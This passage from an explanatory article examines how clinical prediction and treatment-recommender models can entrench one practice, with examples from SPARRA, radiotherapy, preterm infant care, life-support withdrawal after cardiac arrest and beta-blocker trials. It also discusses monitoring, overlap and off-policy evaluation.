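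In the lock-in example, the estimate for B stayed at 15%. Here the estimate falls from 9% to 0% because the model predicts survival without accounting for treatment. The 9% was based partly on patients who received ECMO, and the 0% comes from patients who did not. A doctor who read the 0% as the chance of survival with ECMO would find the refusal even easier to justify.

The original decision might also have rested on little data. If the 9% came from 9 survivors among 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4%, well below the threshold, to about 16%, well above it. Low survival is a questionable reason to refuse treatment in any case, because a patient who is very likely to die can still benefit from it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that this may be true of transplant patients. Real hospitals would probably follow such a model less strictly, and a few exceptions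 would keep some evidence in the records.

### How Scotland updated SPARRA

The six researchers who had described naive updating later faced it in Scotland's health service, when working with SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission). This score estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and general practitioners (GPs) can use it to identify patients who need extra care. The health service introduced version 3 in 2012–13 and kept the same formula for about a decade.

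*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4 of a risk score, built from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. GPs could see version 3 scores throughout that period. If a score led a GP to arrange help that prevented an admission, the records would show a high-risk patient who stayed out of hospital, and version 4 would underestimate the risk for similar patients. The researchers could not measure this effect because version 3 was so widely available that they had no comparable patients without it. Version 3 was less affected because earlier versions had covered under 30% of the population.

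In principle, GPs could look at the version 3 score, act on it, and only then look at the version 4 score, which would match the conditions in which the researchers trained version 4. Liley and colleagues considered this impractical and proposed giving GPs only the higher of the two scores. Suppose version 3 gives a patient a 40% risk and version 4 gives 25%, partly because GPs have been helping similar patients. GPs would see 40%, so they would probably keep helping such patients.

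This rule slightly reduced the accuracy gained from the new version. It prevents version 4 from lowering anyone's score, even when a lower score would be correct. If better treatment has made a condition less dangerous since 2012, patients with that condition will keep their old, higher score and may receive attention that others need more. That is probably acceptable for an emergency admission score, since missing a patient at high risk is usually worse than checking on one at low risk.

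A treatment recommender has no equally safe way to err. Its developer could prevent the kind of decline in the ECMO example by keeping the records from before the recommender was introduced. But if 3 of the first 20 patients on B died, those records would still make A look better.

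## Why routine performance checks can miss the problem

A hospital worried about a locked-in recommender would probably begin by checking whether its predictions still come true. Researchers usually check discrimination and calibration.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk, and it is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model predicts a 10% risk of death for each of 1,000 patients, about 100 of them will die.

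Both measures compare predictions with outcomes under the treatment each patient received, so neither shows how those patients would have fared on the other treatment. In the two-worlds example, the model is perfectly calibrated whether B would have halved mortality or doubled it.

A calibrated prediction can lead to a worse decision. In an example from *2-Step Agent* (2026), a decision maker sees a perfectly calibrated prediction but misjudges how much treatment past patients received, and so concludes that a helpful treatment is harmful. With a correct belief about past treatment, the decision maker makes the right choice from the same prediction.

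*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) reviews a proof that acting on a well-calibrated model is, on average, at least as good as treating everyone or no one, though some subgroups can still do worse. But the proof counts it as a gain to treat a patient who would have had the event, so it assumes that treatment helps.

A model with a high AUC can still produce many false alerts. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, the model with the highest AUC (0.961) would have required staff to check between 17.6 and 564 alerts for each true case, depending on the setting. Another model, with an AUC of 0.924, would have required only 1.5 to 2.4 checks per true case.

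### How a harmful model can raise its AUC

A model can harm patients and discriminate better as a result. The conditions for this are set out by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Their set-up has one treatment, which a patient either gets or doesn't, one outcome that either happens or doesn't, and one feature x that divides patients into two groups. Before the model arrives, doctors ignore this feature and treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they follow the policy

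π(x) = 1 (treat) if f(x) > λ, and 0 (don't treat) otherwise

where f(x) is the predicted chance of the outcome and λ is a threshold. The outcome can be good, such as surviving six months, or bad, such as a heart attack. The mix of patients stays the same, and the new policy treats one group but not the other, so deployment changes the treatment of exactly one group.

The model is harmful if that group does worse than before. It is self-fulfilling if

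AUC after deployment ≥ AUC before deployment

The main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit and continues treating those who don't.

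Suppose there are 500 patients in each group, and radiotherapy doubles survival for fast-growing tumours but does nothing for slow-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing treated | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.71 |

The model leads to 100 extra deaths, but its AUC rises. It had already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as more likely to die, and withholding treatment made that ranking more accurate.

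In this set-up, the AUC rises whenever the gap between the groups widens, whether the group with the better prognosis improved or the other group got worse. An analyst has to know what doctors did before to tell which happened.

| Patients treated after deployment | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
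| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

If doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good prognosis and it never makes anyone worse, the AUC cannot fall. This holds however well the model discriminated beforehand, so a good validation study does not protect against the problem.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested whether such cases need extreme assumptions by calculating the AUC before and after deployment for several thousand combinations of group size, past policy and treatment effect. The odds ratios for the treatment ranged from 1/2.5 to 2.5. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the effects were modest, and even when the treatment helped patients on average. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment.

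The set-up is deliberately simple. The table above would not be reliable for the running example, because doctors there gave B to 30% of similar patients, so the past policy was not constant. Still, the radiotherapy case shows that a rising AUC can accompany serious harm.

### Calibration before and after deployment

A calibration check would have caught the radiotherapy error at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But if the centre then retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 20%, which would match the next year's records.

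Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated, without retraining, on records from both before and after deployment, then for each of the two groups, either the policy did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. This is because the model's prediction for a group equals the group's outcome rate under both the old and new policies, so the rate cannot have changed. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

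That conclusion depends on the two groups having different predictions. If a model gives several kinds of patients the same prediction, errors can cancel. Suppose the model predicts 20% mortality for two equally large groups, and the new treatment lowers actual mortality to 10% in one and raises it to 30% in the other. Overall mortality is still 20%, so the model stays calibrated even though its use has harmed one of the groups.

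"Useless" is also too strong if treatment has harms that the outcome does not measure. If the centre had stopped irradiating the slow-growing tumours instead, survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 500 patients would have avoided the side effects.

### When a useful model looks inaccurate

Successful treatment can make a good model appear to fail. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when ward patients with sepsis are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If these work, the blood pressure never drops, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

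Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 45 of the other 900 would develop low blood pressure, which gives the model an AUC of 0.76. If treating the flagged patients prevents 40 of their 60 cases, the AUC falls to 0.61, and the share of flagged patients who develop low blood pressure falls from 60% to 20%. A manager who looked only at these figures might switch the model off, and the 40 cases would return.

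Real monitoring data can be just as ambiguous. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one model's ratio of observed to expected readmissions seemed to drift down in the last year of a four-year review. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, point out that the hospital may have been preventing readmissions or the model may have been losing calibration.

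Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model. If they follow it closely and its accuracy falls, the treatment it prompts may be working. This helps, but an outdated model would produce the same pattern.

The loss of overlap limits statistical corrections for this problem. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a readmission model that suddenly became less accurate and compared ways of detecting the change. Monitoring that ignored treatment was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but among the slowest in other scenarios. Reweighting by the probability of treatment removes the bias but requires overlap, which is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because clinicians then have more reason to follow it.

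The most powerful method in the simulation checked whether predictions were overconfident given the treatment each patient received. It did not need overlap, but it gives little weight to rarely used treatments. If nobody receives treatment B, it can't detect a wrong prediction for B.

### Agreement with current practice

Before deployment, a system's agreement with doctors is somewhat informative, because their choices reflect knowledge that the system may lack. After deployment, the system has influenced those choices. In the running example, a system that always recommends A would match 70% of prescriptions before anyone used it. At coverage of 0.9 and deference of 0.95, it would match almost 96%, with no new evidence that A is better. A rival that always recommended B would drop from matching 30% of prescriptions to about 4%.

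A model's agreement with clinicians is only as reliable as their judgement. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) analyses a model that has learned to repeat the clinician's judgement. Clinicians are right 90% of the time for one group of patients and 60% for another. Because the model always agrees with them, its accuracy is also 90% and 60%, but it is equally confident in both groups.

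### Why offline comparisons favour the incumbent

Before trying a rival recommender on patients, a hospital would probably test it on past records, which is called off-policy evaluation. At the same coverage and deference, a year's records include 9,565 patients who received what the incumbent recommends and 435 who received what the rival recommends. The margin of error for mortality is about 0.6 percentage points for the incumbent and 2.8 for the rival.

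Gottesman and colleagues found the same imbalance in their sepsis data. They could estimate the value of the doctors' own policy with high confidence, but their estimates for the alternatives varied too much for firm conclusions. The developers of the AI Clinician, another sepsis algorithm, acknowledge in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that one can infer little from the records where the algorithm and the doctors disagree, regardless of which was right.

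Rules for choosing which systems to test can make this uncertainty favor the incumbent. *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) describes a company that allowed a new policy into a live experiment only if its estimated reward was higher than the existing policy's, with low variance. Suppose a hospital required a statistically significant improvement, and B actually cut mortality from 10% to 8%. With 435 patients on B, the rival would pass only about a third of the time. If it failed, the hospital would keep the incumbent and continue to collect records mostly about A.

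Training methods can have a similar effect. Some deliberately lower the estimated value of treatments that appear rarely in the records, as Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. In their system, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes several treatments, and a second model picks the one with the best estimated outcome. On past intensive care patients, the system's estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' policy.

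But the second model can pick only from what the first proposes. Suppose the first model drew eight proposals at random in proportion to past prescriptions. B would be among them 94% of the time if 30% of past patients had received it, 30% of the time if 4.35% had, and 2% of the time if 0.3% had.

This caution is reasonable because rarely used treatments can also look better than they are. Gottesman and colleagues found that their algorithms tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, and the algorithms had no records of what happened without it. Requiring low variance guards against such errors, but it also excludes good rivals that have too little support in the records.

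### Testing with random predictions

A proposal from July 2026 would test directly whether predictions change outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl randomly assign one of two predictions to each case, with equal probability and whatever the person's features, and then compare the outcomes of the two groups with a standard statistical test. They intend this for the period before a developer trains a model. If outcomes occur at rates α₀ and α₁ in the two groups, their formula for the number of cases needed in each is

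N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.841 is the cutoff for significance at the 5% level. If the prediction fully determined the treatment, and mortality were 10% on A and 8% on B, N would be about 1,570. That is too optimistic for planning a study, because with N cases per group the test would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection would take about 3,200 per group.

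Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on six datasets, including ones on breast cancer and diabetes, after adding simulated effects. It worked well for large effects but often failed for small ones. They found no existing dataset collected to study the question, so they used real data from a Japanese fashion website that had randomized where recommended items appeared on the page. They treated placement as the prediction and clicks as the outcome. In the full data, placement affected clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The men's effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

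In a clinic, doctors who knew that the advice was random would have little reason to follow it, and hiding this would deceive them. If they followed it half the time, the difference in mortality would halve and the test would need about four times as many patients. To measure one-year mortality, the hospital would also have to wait a year after the last patient joined the test. Assigning a prediction at random would be unethical if it might lead doctors to withdraw curative treatment.

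A useful recommender is supposed to change outcomes, so detecting an effect is no sign of a fault. The advice can also be harmful even when the check finds no average effect, because if B helps older patients and harms younger ones, the two effects can cancel. Where doctors consider both treatments acceptable, it is more informative to randomize the recommendation itself and compare outcomes within groups of patients, much as in an ordinary clinical trial.

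### What to monitor besides accuracy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that monitoring should focus on changes in treatment policy and patient outcomes. The American and European regulatory documents they reviewed call for monitoring after deployment but seem to concentrate on predictive performance. For the running example, with 10,000 patients a year and equally good treatments, the difference would look like this:

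| Quantity | Before the recommender | Coverage 0.9, deference 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mortality on A | 10% | 10% |
| Observed mortality on A | 10% | 10% |
| Share of patients on B | 30% | 4.35% |
| Patients on B | 3,000 | 435 |
| Margin of error for mortality on B | ±1.1 points | ±2.8 points |

An accuracy check would cover only the first two rows. A hospital could report the next two rows and the overlap diagnostics described earlier without waiting for outcomes.

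The hospital should report treatment shares for each group of similar patients as well as overall. Accuracy needs the same breakdown, as Vanderbilt's experience with a model that predicts suicidal behaviour shows. The number of patients staff would have to screen to find one true case jumped from a monthly median of 19 to 136. Davis and colleagues traced the increase to the hospital applying the model to a much broader population. Among the original kind of patients, the figure was still only 22.

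Feng and colleagues propose tracking the probability of treatment alongside accuracy, and down-weighting or dropping subgroups with poor overlap. This makes the accuracy figures steadier but can remove the patients for whom the comparison is disappearing, so the report should list those subgroups separately.

The report should also include coverage, deference and clinicians' reasons for overriding the advice. An analyst would need those reasons to judge whether the remaining patients on B are typical. A hospital can measure these things only if it knows whose care the system influenced. After simulating how predictive models degrade one another in intensive care, researchers quoted in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* urged health systems to start tracking such patients promptly.

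Finally, the report should compare outcomes for each patient group and treatment with those from the years before deployment. A worsening trend would be a reason to investigate, though new drugs or other changes in care could also cause it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer to give the model to a random selection of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

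## Medical cases in which uniform practice hid a treatment's effect

Uniform practice hid treatments' effects long before AI recommenders existed. If doctors agree that a treatment is hopeless for some patients, or necessary for all of them, few patients are treated differently, and the outcomes tend to seem to prove the doctors right. This has happened with very premature babies, with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest and, less clearly, with people recovering from a heart attack. Researchers learned more about the babies and coma patients by comparing hospitals or countries with different practices, and they ran new randomized trials for the heart attack patients.

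### Infants born at 22 to 24 weeks

Pregnancy normally lasts about 40 weeks. When a baby is born at 22 to 24 weeks, doctors and parents must choose between active treatment, such as a breathing tube, and comfort care, which aims to prevent suffering without prolonging life. *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Rysavy, Li and colleagues, 2015) examines this choice in 4,987 infants born before 27 weeks at 24 American hospitals between 2006 and 2011. It also reports how many were alive 18 to 22 months after their due date.

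| Weeks of pregnancy | Received active treatment | Survival, all infants | Survival, treated infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22.1% | 5.1% | 23.1% |
| 23 | 71.8% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| 24 | 97.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 26 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 81.6% |

All 658 untreated infants in the follow-up died within 24 hours of birth. Survival in each row is therefore roughly

survival of all infants = share treated × survival of treated infants

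At 22 weeks this gives 0.221 × 0.231 ≈ 0.051. The 5.1% is accurate, but it is low partly because hospitals treated so few of these babies. Four of the 24 hospitals treated none, so their records contained no survivors and no evidence about what treatment could achieve. Rysavy and colleagues warn that such low survival rates can seem to justify withholding treatment from later babies, which keeps the rates low.

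The survival rate of treated infants is more informative, but it may overstate how many untreated infants would have survived with treatment, because doctors did not choose at random whom to treat. Untreated infants were more often small for their age and in poor condition one minute after birth. Among infants born at 22 weeks, 27.8% of those treated and 4.7% of those untreated had mothers who received glucocorticoids, which help a baby's lungs mature before birth. That difference is hard to interpret, since giving the drugs may already have been part of a plan to treat the baby. Only about 18 treated infants born at 22 weeks survived, and the 95% confidence interval for their survival rate is 15% to 34%.

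Differences between hospitals offered a better comparison. Among the middle half of hospitals, the share of infants born at 22 weeks who received treatment ranged from 7.7% to 100%. After adjustment for characteristics such as birth weight, the hospital of birth accounted for 71% of the variation in treatment at that age. Hospitals' treatment rates accounted for 78% of the differences between hospitals in survival at 22 and 23 weeks, and for 22% at 24 weeks. At 25 and 26 weeks, treatment rates explained almost none of these differences, because nearly every hospital treated nearly every infant.

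Treatment may not explain all of the difference at 22 and 23 weeks, because hospitals that treat more of these infants may also treat them better. Among hospitals that treated every infant born at 24 weeks, adjusted survival still ranged from 42.4% to 69.9%. Rysavy and colleagues could not tell whether hospitals differed because of their policies, their culture or the wishes of the families they served.

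Later research in Europe found similar patterns. *Intensity of perinatal care, extreme prematurity and sensorimotor outcome*, a French study, notes that doctors select which babies to treat both before birth and in the delivery room, so the treated babies are not typical. Its companion, *Intensity of perinatal care for extremely preterm babies and outcomes*, reduces this problem by scoring whole hospitals on how actively they cared for extremely preterm pregnancies and babies. Babies born before 27 weeks had better survival at the more active hospitals.

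In Sweden, 9.8% of infants born alive at 22 weeks between 2004 and 2007 survived for a year, and regions where care was more intensive had lower infant mortality. *Changes in perinatal management and outcomes of extremely preterm infants* reports that some regions adopted more active care early on, but national guidelines only recommended that doctors consider active care from 22 weeks in 2016.

Some centres that actively treat all such infants now report survival of 50% to 70%, even at 22 weeks, according to the review *Neonatal Outcome and Treatment Perspectives of Preterm Infants*. That is more than twice the American figure for treated infants, but the decision to treat probably does not explain the whole gap. Neonatal care has improved, and these centres may receive mothers early enough to prepare for the birth. They also get more practice, and a hospital that almost never treats babies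 at 22 weeks will probably be worse at it. Uniform practice can therefore reduce a treatment's benefit as well as hide it.

Survival is also only part of what parents want to know. Of the infants born at 22 weeks who were treated in the American study, 15.4% survived without severe impairment and 9.0% without moderate or severe impairment. Some families would choose comfort care even if they knew these chances exactly.

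### Withdrawal of life support after cardiac arrest

Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors look for signs of severe brain damage, and if they expect no meaningful recovery, the hospital often withdraws life support and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will see the recovery that would have revealed the error. Where doctors always withdraw support from patients they judge hopeless, the records contain no similar patients who stayed on it.

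Other countries, where doctors rarely withdraw life support after cardiac arrest, provide the missing comparison. South Korean hospitals do not routinely withdraw it because medical and legal norms do not permit it, according to *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome*. Withdrawal is also rare in some parts of Italy. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) used these differences to study 497 patients from two international trials of temperature control. Doctors had withdrawn support from all 497 more than 72 hours after the arrest because of a poor neurological prognosis.

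The researchers matched these patients with Korean and Italian patients who had stayed on support. They used a propensity score for withdrawal and required each pair to have the same number of poor signs from the European guidelines, such as an absent brain response to nerve stimulation. A good outcome meant that the patient could manage basic daily activities independently after six months.

| Patients compared | Good outcome, support withdrawn | Good outcome, support continued |
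|---|---|---|
| Two or more poor signs, Korean controls | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| Two or more poor signs, Italian controls | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| All matched patients, Korean controls | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| All matched patients, Italian controls | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

Doctors seem to have been right about patients with at least two poor signs. Continued support kept some of them alive (15% of the Korean controls and 25% of the Italian ones), but all the survivors had severe disability. The results are more worrying for patients with at most one poor sign, because roughly 37% of such controls in South Korea and 46% in Italy must have recovered. The paper's abstract gives their recovery rates as 18% and 26%, but those figures cover all matched controls. About half of the matched controls had two or more poor signs, and nobody in that half recovered.

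Those rates probably overstate how many patients died because life support was withdrawn. Half of the withdrawals came after 143 hours, and the propensity score did not include whether a patient was still unconscious by then. A control who woke on the fifth day counts as a recovery, but doctors would never have withdrawn support from a patient who had woken. The groups also differed in medical care and cause of cardiac arrest. Few controls had the highest propensity scores, so overlap was weak for the patients most likely to lose support.

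When Lagebrant and colleagues matched all eligible patients, including those who never faced withdrawal, 31% to 32% had a good outcome in both settings. This comparison can't show whether withdrawal did much harm, because a difference in other care could easily hide the effect. The researchers estimated that about 88 of the patients who lost support would otherwise have recovered well, which is only 3% of the 2,768 eligible patients in the two trials.

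May, Ruthazer and colleagues (2019), in *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*, studied about 2,700 patients, 17% of whom had life support withdrawn early. All patients in this group died, while 21% of matched patients whose support was not withdrawn early had a good outcome. Early withdrawal was more common in the United States, even after adjustment for other factors. The main concern is confounding, because doctors may have continued treatment when they saw encouraging signs missing from the data.

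*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* provides evidence on the other side, from a hospital where doctors usually observed patients for at least seven days before withdrawing life support. Some patients stayed on support despite poor signs, and none of them made an unexpected late recovery. This supports careful prognosis after a long wait, but provides little evidence about hospitals that decide sooner.

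In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 specialists to review the cases of 1,431 patients who had died at one American centre. Three or four specialists reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it this high | All reviewing experts thought it this high |
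|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| At least 5% | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| At least 10% | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

These are opinions about chances, so they don't show that all 913 deaths were preventable. The experts had also trained in a system where doctors rarely learn of their mistakes, and they knew that the patients had died. They correctly gave high chances to 30 patients who had recovered, but nobody could check their estimates for those who died. Of the 1,431 patients, 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors might have withheld treatment in ways that the records did not show.

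Of all 2,391 patients, 26% recovered consciousness and left hospital. Without expert opinion, the data can't rule out that every patient with an uncertain outcome would have done so too, which would have raised the figure to 86%.

Researchers can't ethically settle the question by withdrawing life support at random, but they can randomize how hospitals reach the decision. *Improving Appropriate Neurologic Prognostication after Cardiac Arrest* (Scales, Golan and colleagues, 2016) reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which hospitals adopt a programme at different, randomly assigned times. The programme aimed to get doctors to follow recommendations for prognosis, which include waiting long enough before withdrawing life support.

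### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Doctors have long prescribed them as standard treatment after a heart attack, based on trials from the early 1980s. Since then, hospitals have begun to routinely reopen blocked arteries and give patients statins and better drugs against blood clots, so researchers began to ask whether beta-blockers still help patients whose hearts pump normally.

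Doctors measure how well the heart pumps by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. At least 50% counts as preserved and 40% to 49% as mildly reduced. American guidelines gave beta-blockers their strongest recommendation for all heart attack patients, while European guidelines gave a weaker one for those without a reduced ejection fraction.

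Health records are a poor way to tell whether beta-blockers help after a heart attack where nearly everyone takes them. Patients who don't take them may have a medical reason, such as a very slow heartbeat, that could also affect their prognosis. Three large trials therefore assigned patients at random to a beta-blocker or no beta-blocker. They were REDUCE-AMI, reported in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction and Preserved Ejection Fraction* (Yndigegn, Lindahl and colleagues, 2024); REBOOT, reported in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction without Reduced Ejection Fraction* (Ibanez, Latini and Rossello, 2025); and BETAMI-DANBLOCK, reported in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction in Patients without Heart Failure* (Munkhaugen, Kristensen and Halvorsen, 2025).

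| | REDUCE-AMI | REBOOT | BETAMI-DANBLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Mostly Sweden | Spain and Italy | Norway and Denmark |
| Patients | 5,020 | 8,438 | 5,574 |
| Ejection fraction | At least 50% | Above 40% | At least 40% |
| Main outcome | Death or heart attack | Death, heart attack or hospital admission for heart failure | Death, heart attack, unplanned artery procedure, stroke, heart failure or dangerous heart rhythm |
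| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |

The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred with and without the drug, and a value below 1 favours the drug. Only BETAMI-DANBLOCK found a clear benefit. Most of it came from fewer heart attacks (5.0% with the drug and 6.7% without). Deaths hardly differed (4.2% with the drug and 4.4% without), although the American College of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β?* (2026) describes the benefit as a reduction in mortality and major cardiovascular events.

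The results conflict less than they seem. All three intervals include hazard ratios from 0.89 to 0.98, so every trial is compatible with a small benefit. The studies also counted different outcomes and included different patients. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 17,801 patients with a preserved ejection fraction from these trials and a smaller Japanese one. Death, heart attack or heart failure occurred in 8.1% of patients on beta-blockers and 8.3% of the others, a hazard ratio of 0.97 with an interval from 0.87 to 1.07. A modest reduction in heart attacks alone remains possible.

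Randomization greatly reduced the number of patients needed for this precision. If only 5% of patients in ordinary records had gone without the drug, matching the pooled interval would have taken about 94,000 patients, even without confounding.

The old policy was right for some patients. In *Secondary prevention with beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, Munkhaugen, Bakken and colleagues (2026) conclude from the recent evidence that beta-blockers help patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction. A system that responded to the trials by advising against the drug for all heart attack patients would harm this group. The trials tested starting or withholding the drug soon after the heart attack, so they don't directly show what happens when someone stops taking it after several years.

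### Overlap, confounding and changing care

Missing overlap was the main problem at hospitals that never treated babies at 22 weeks, and wherever doctors withdrew support from every patient they judged hopeless. Comparing hospitals or countries restored some overlap but introduced confounding by whatever else differed between them. The original evidence for beta-blockers came from randomized trials, which provided both good overlap and protection against confounding. Other parts of the treatment have since changed, and the drug may add less now that hospitals reopen arteries. Another possible explanation is that patients with weaker hearts accounted for much of the benefit in the old trials.

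All of these problems could arise under a dominant recommender. The first two cases suggest that uniform practice within hospitals does limited damage as long as practice differs between hospitals. If all 24 American hospitals had, like four of them, treated no one at 22 weeks, survival at that age would have been zero everywhere, and comparing the hospitals would not have revealed the treatment's effect. One recommender used in all 24 could make practice that uniform.

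The beta-blocker trials suggest that even a recommendation backed by excellent evidence needs retesting when other care changes. A system that learned in 1985 to recommend beta-blockers would have followed the best evidence available. If every doctor had taken its advice ever since, researchers could not tell from its records whether the drug still helped patients with normal heart function.

Doctors also learn in a way that resembles retraining. Elmer and colleagues describe how a death after withdrawal reinforces a doctor's belief that the prognosis was poor, much as the new deaths in the ECMO illustration lowered the model's next prediction. The three cases cannot show how common such errors are, because researchers could discover them only where some hospitals, countries or trials treated patients differently.

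### Guidelines compared with software

Researchers have usually been able to make this kind of discovery because guidelines spread slowly and unevenly. Sweden issued national guidance on babies born at 22 weeks about nine years after the births that revealed the regional differences. US hospitals still differ in how often they treat extremely premature infants, according to *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants*. The delay helps researchers, but some babies might have survived if their hospitals had changed sooner.

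Software can shorten the delay to a day. When an update changes the advice for every user at once, researchers can compare patients before and after it, but they have no hospital still using the old policy with which to check for other changes over the same period. Local law and custom would still limit uniformity. A recommender that advised withdrawing life support would have little effect in South Korean hospitals, whatever its market share.

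The publisher of a printed guideline doesn't know which doctors read it before treating a particular patient. A recommender can record the version in use, the information it received, the advice it gave and whether the doctor followed that advice. If the vendor shares these logs, they would help an analyst work out why similar patients received different treatments.

A recommender could also randomize its advice when both treatments are acceptable and patients agree. REDUCE-AMI took from September 2017 to May 2023 to enrol 5,020 patients, even though it recruited through an existing patient registry. In the running example, a recommender with a coverage of 0.9 advises on 9,000 patients a year and could enrol that many in about seven months if all of them took part. Researchers would still have to wait years for the outcomes, and doctors would have to follow the assigned advice.

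Where randomizing individual patients would be unethical, a developer could release an update to hospitals in random order, as Scales and colleagues did with their programme. This would restore some of the gradual adoption seen with guidelines, but which hospitals changed first would be random.

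## What can still be estimated from the records

A hospital that has relied on one recommender for years may have little data besides the resulting records. An analyst can still learn something from them by studying fewer patients, asking about a smaller change in treatment, or reporting a range instead of a single figure. Sometimes the recommender leads doctors to treat similar patients differently, and these differences can replace some of the variation it removed.

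### Keeping only the patients with overlap

A recommender may reduce overlap much more for some patients than for others. Suppose doctors almost always follow it in mild cases but often override it in severe ones, so that 25 of 5,000 mild patients and 1,000 of 5,000 severe patients receive treatment B instead of the treatment it recommends. B makes no difference in mild disease and cuts mortality from 15% to 12% in severe disease. Across all patients, B lowers mortality by an average of 1.5 percentage points, but an estimate from one year of records would have a margin of error of 4.4 points, mostly because only 25 mild patients got B.

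Trimming drops patients whose propensity score lies outside a chosen range, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Here it removes the mild patients, whose score is 0.005, and keeps the severe ones, whose score is 0.2. The estimand becomes the average effect in severe disease.

Overlap weighting keeps everyone but weights each patient by the probability of receiving the other treatment, which is 1 − e(x) for a patient on B and e(x) for a patient on A. Each kind of patient then counts in proportion to

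e(x) × (1 − e(x))

which is largest when the score is 0.5. In the example, severe patients make up 97% of the weighted total.

| Method | Patients the answer describes | True effect of B on mortality | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | Everyone | −1.5 points | ±4.4 |
| Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 | Severe cases | −3.0 points | ±2.3 |
| Overlap weighting | 97% severe, 3% mild | −2.9 points | ±2.2 |

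*What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) favors overlap weights over trimming because trimming cutoffs are often arbitrary and different cutoffs can lead to different conclusions. It also recommends comparing the overlap-weighted effect with the effect for everyone, since a large gap suggests that overlap is poor or that the treatment works differently in different patients.

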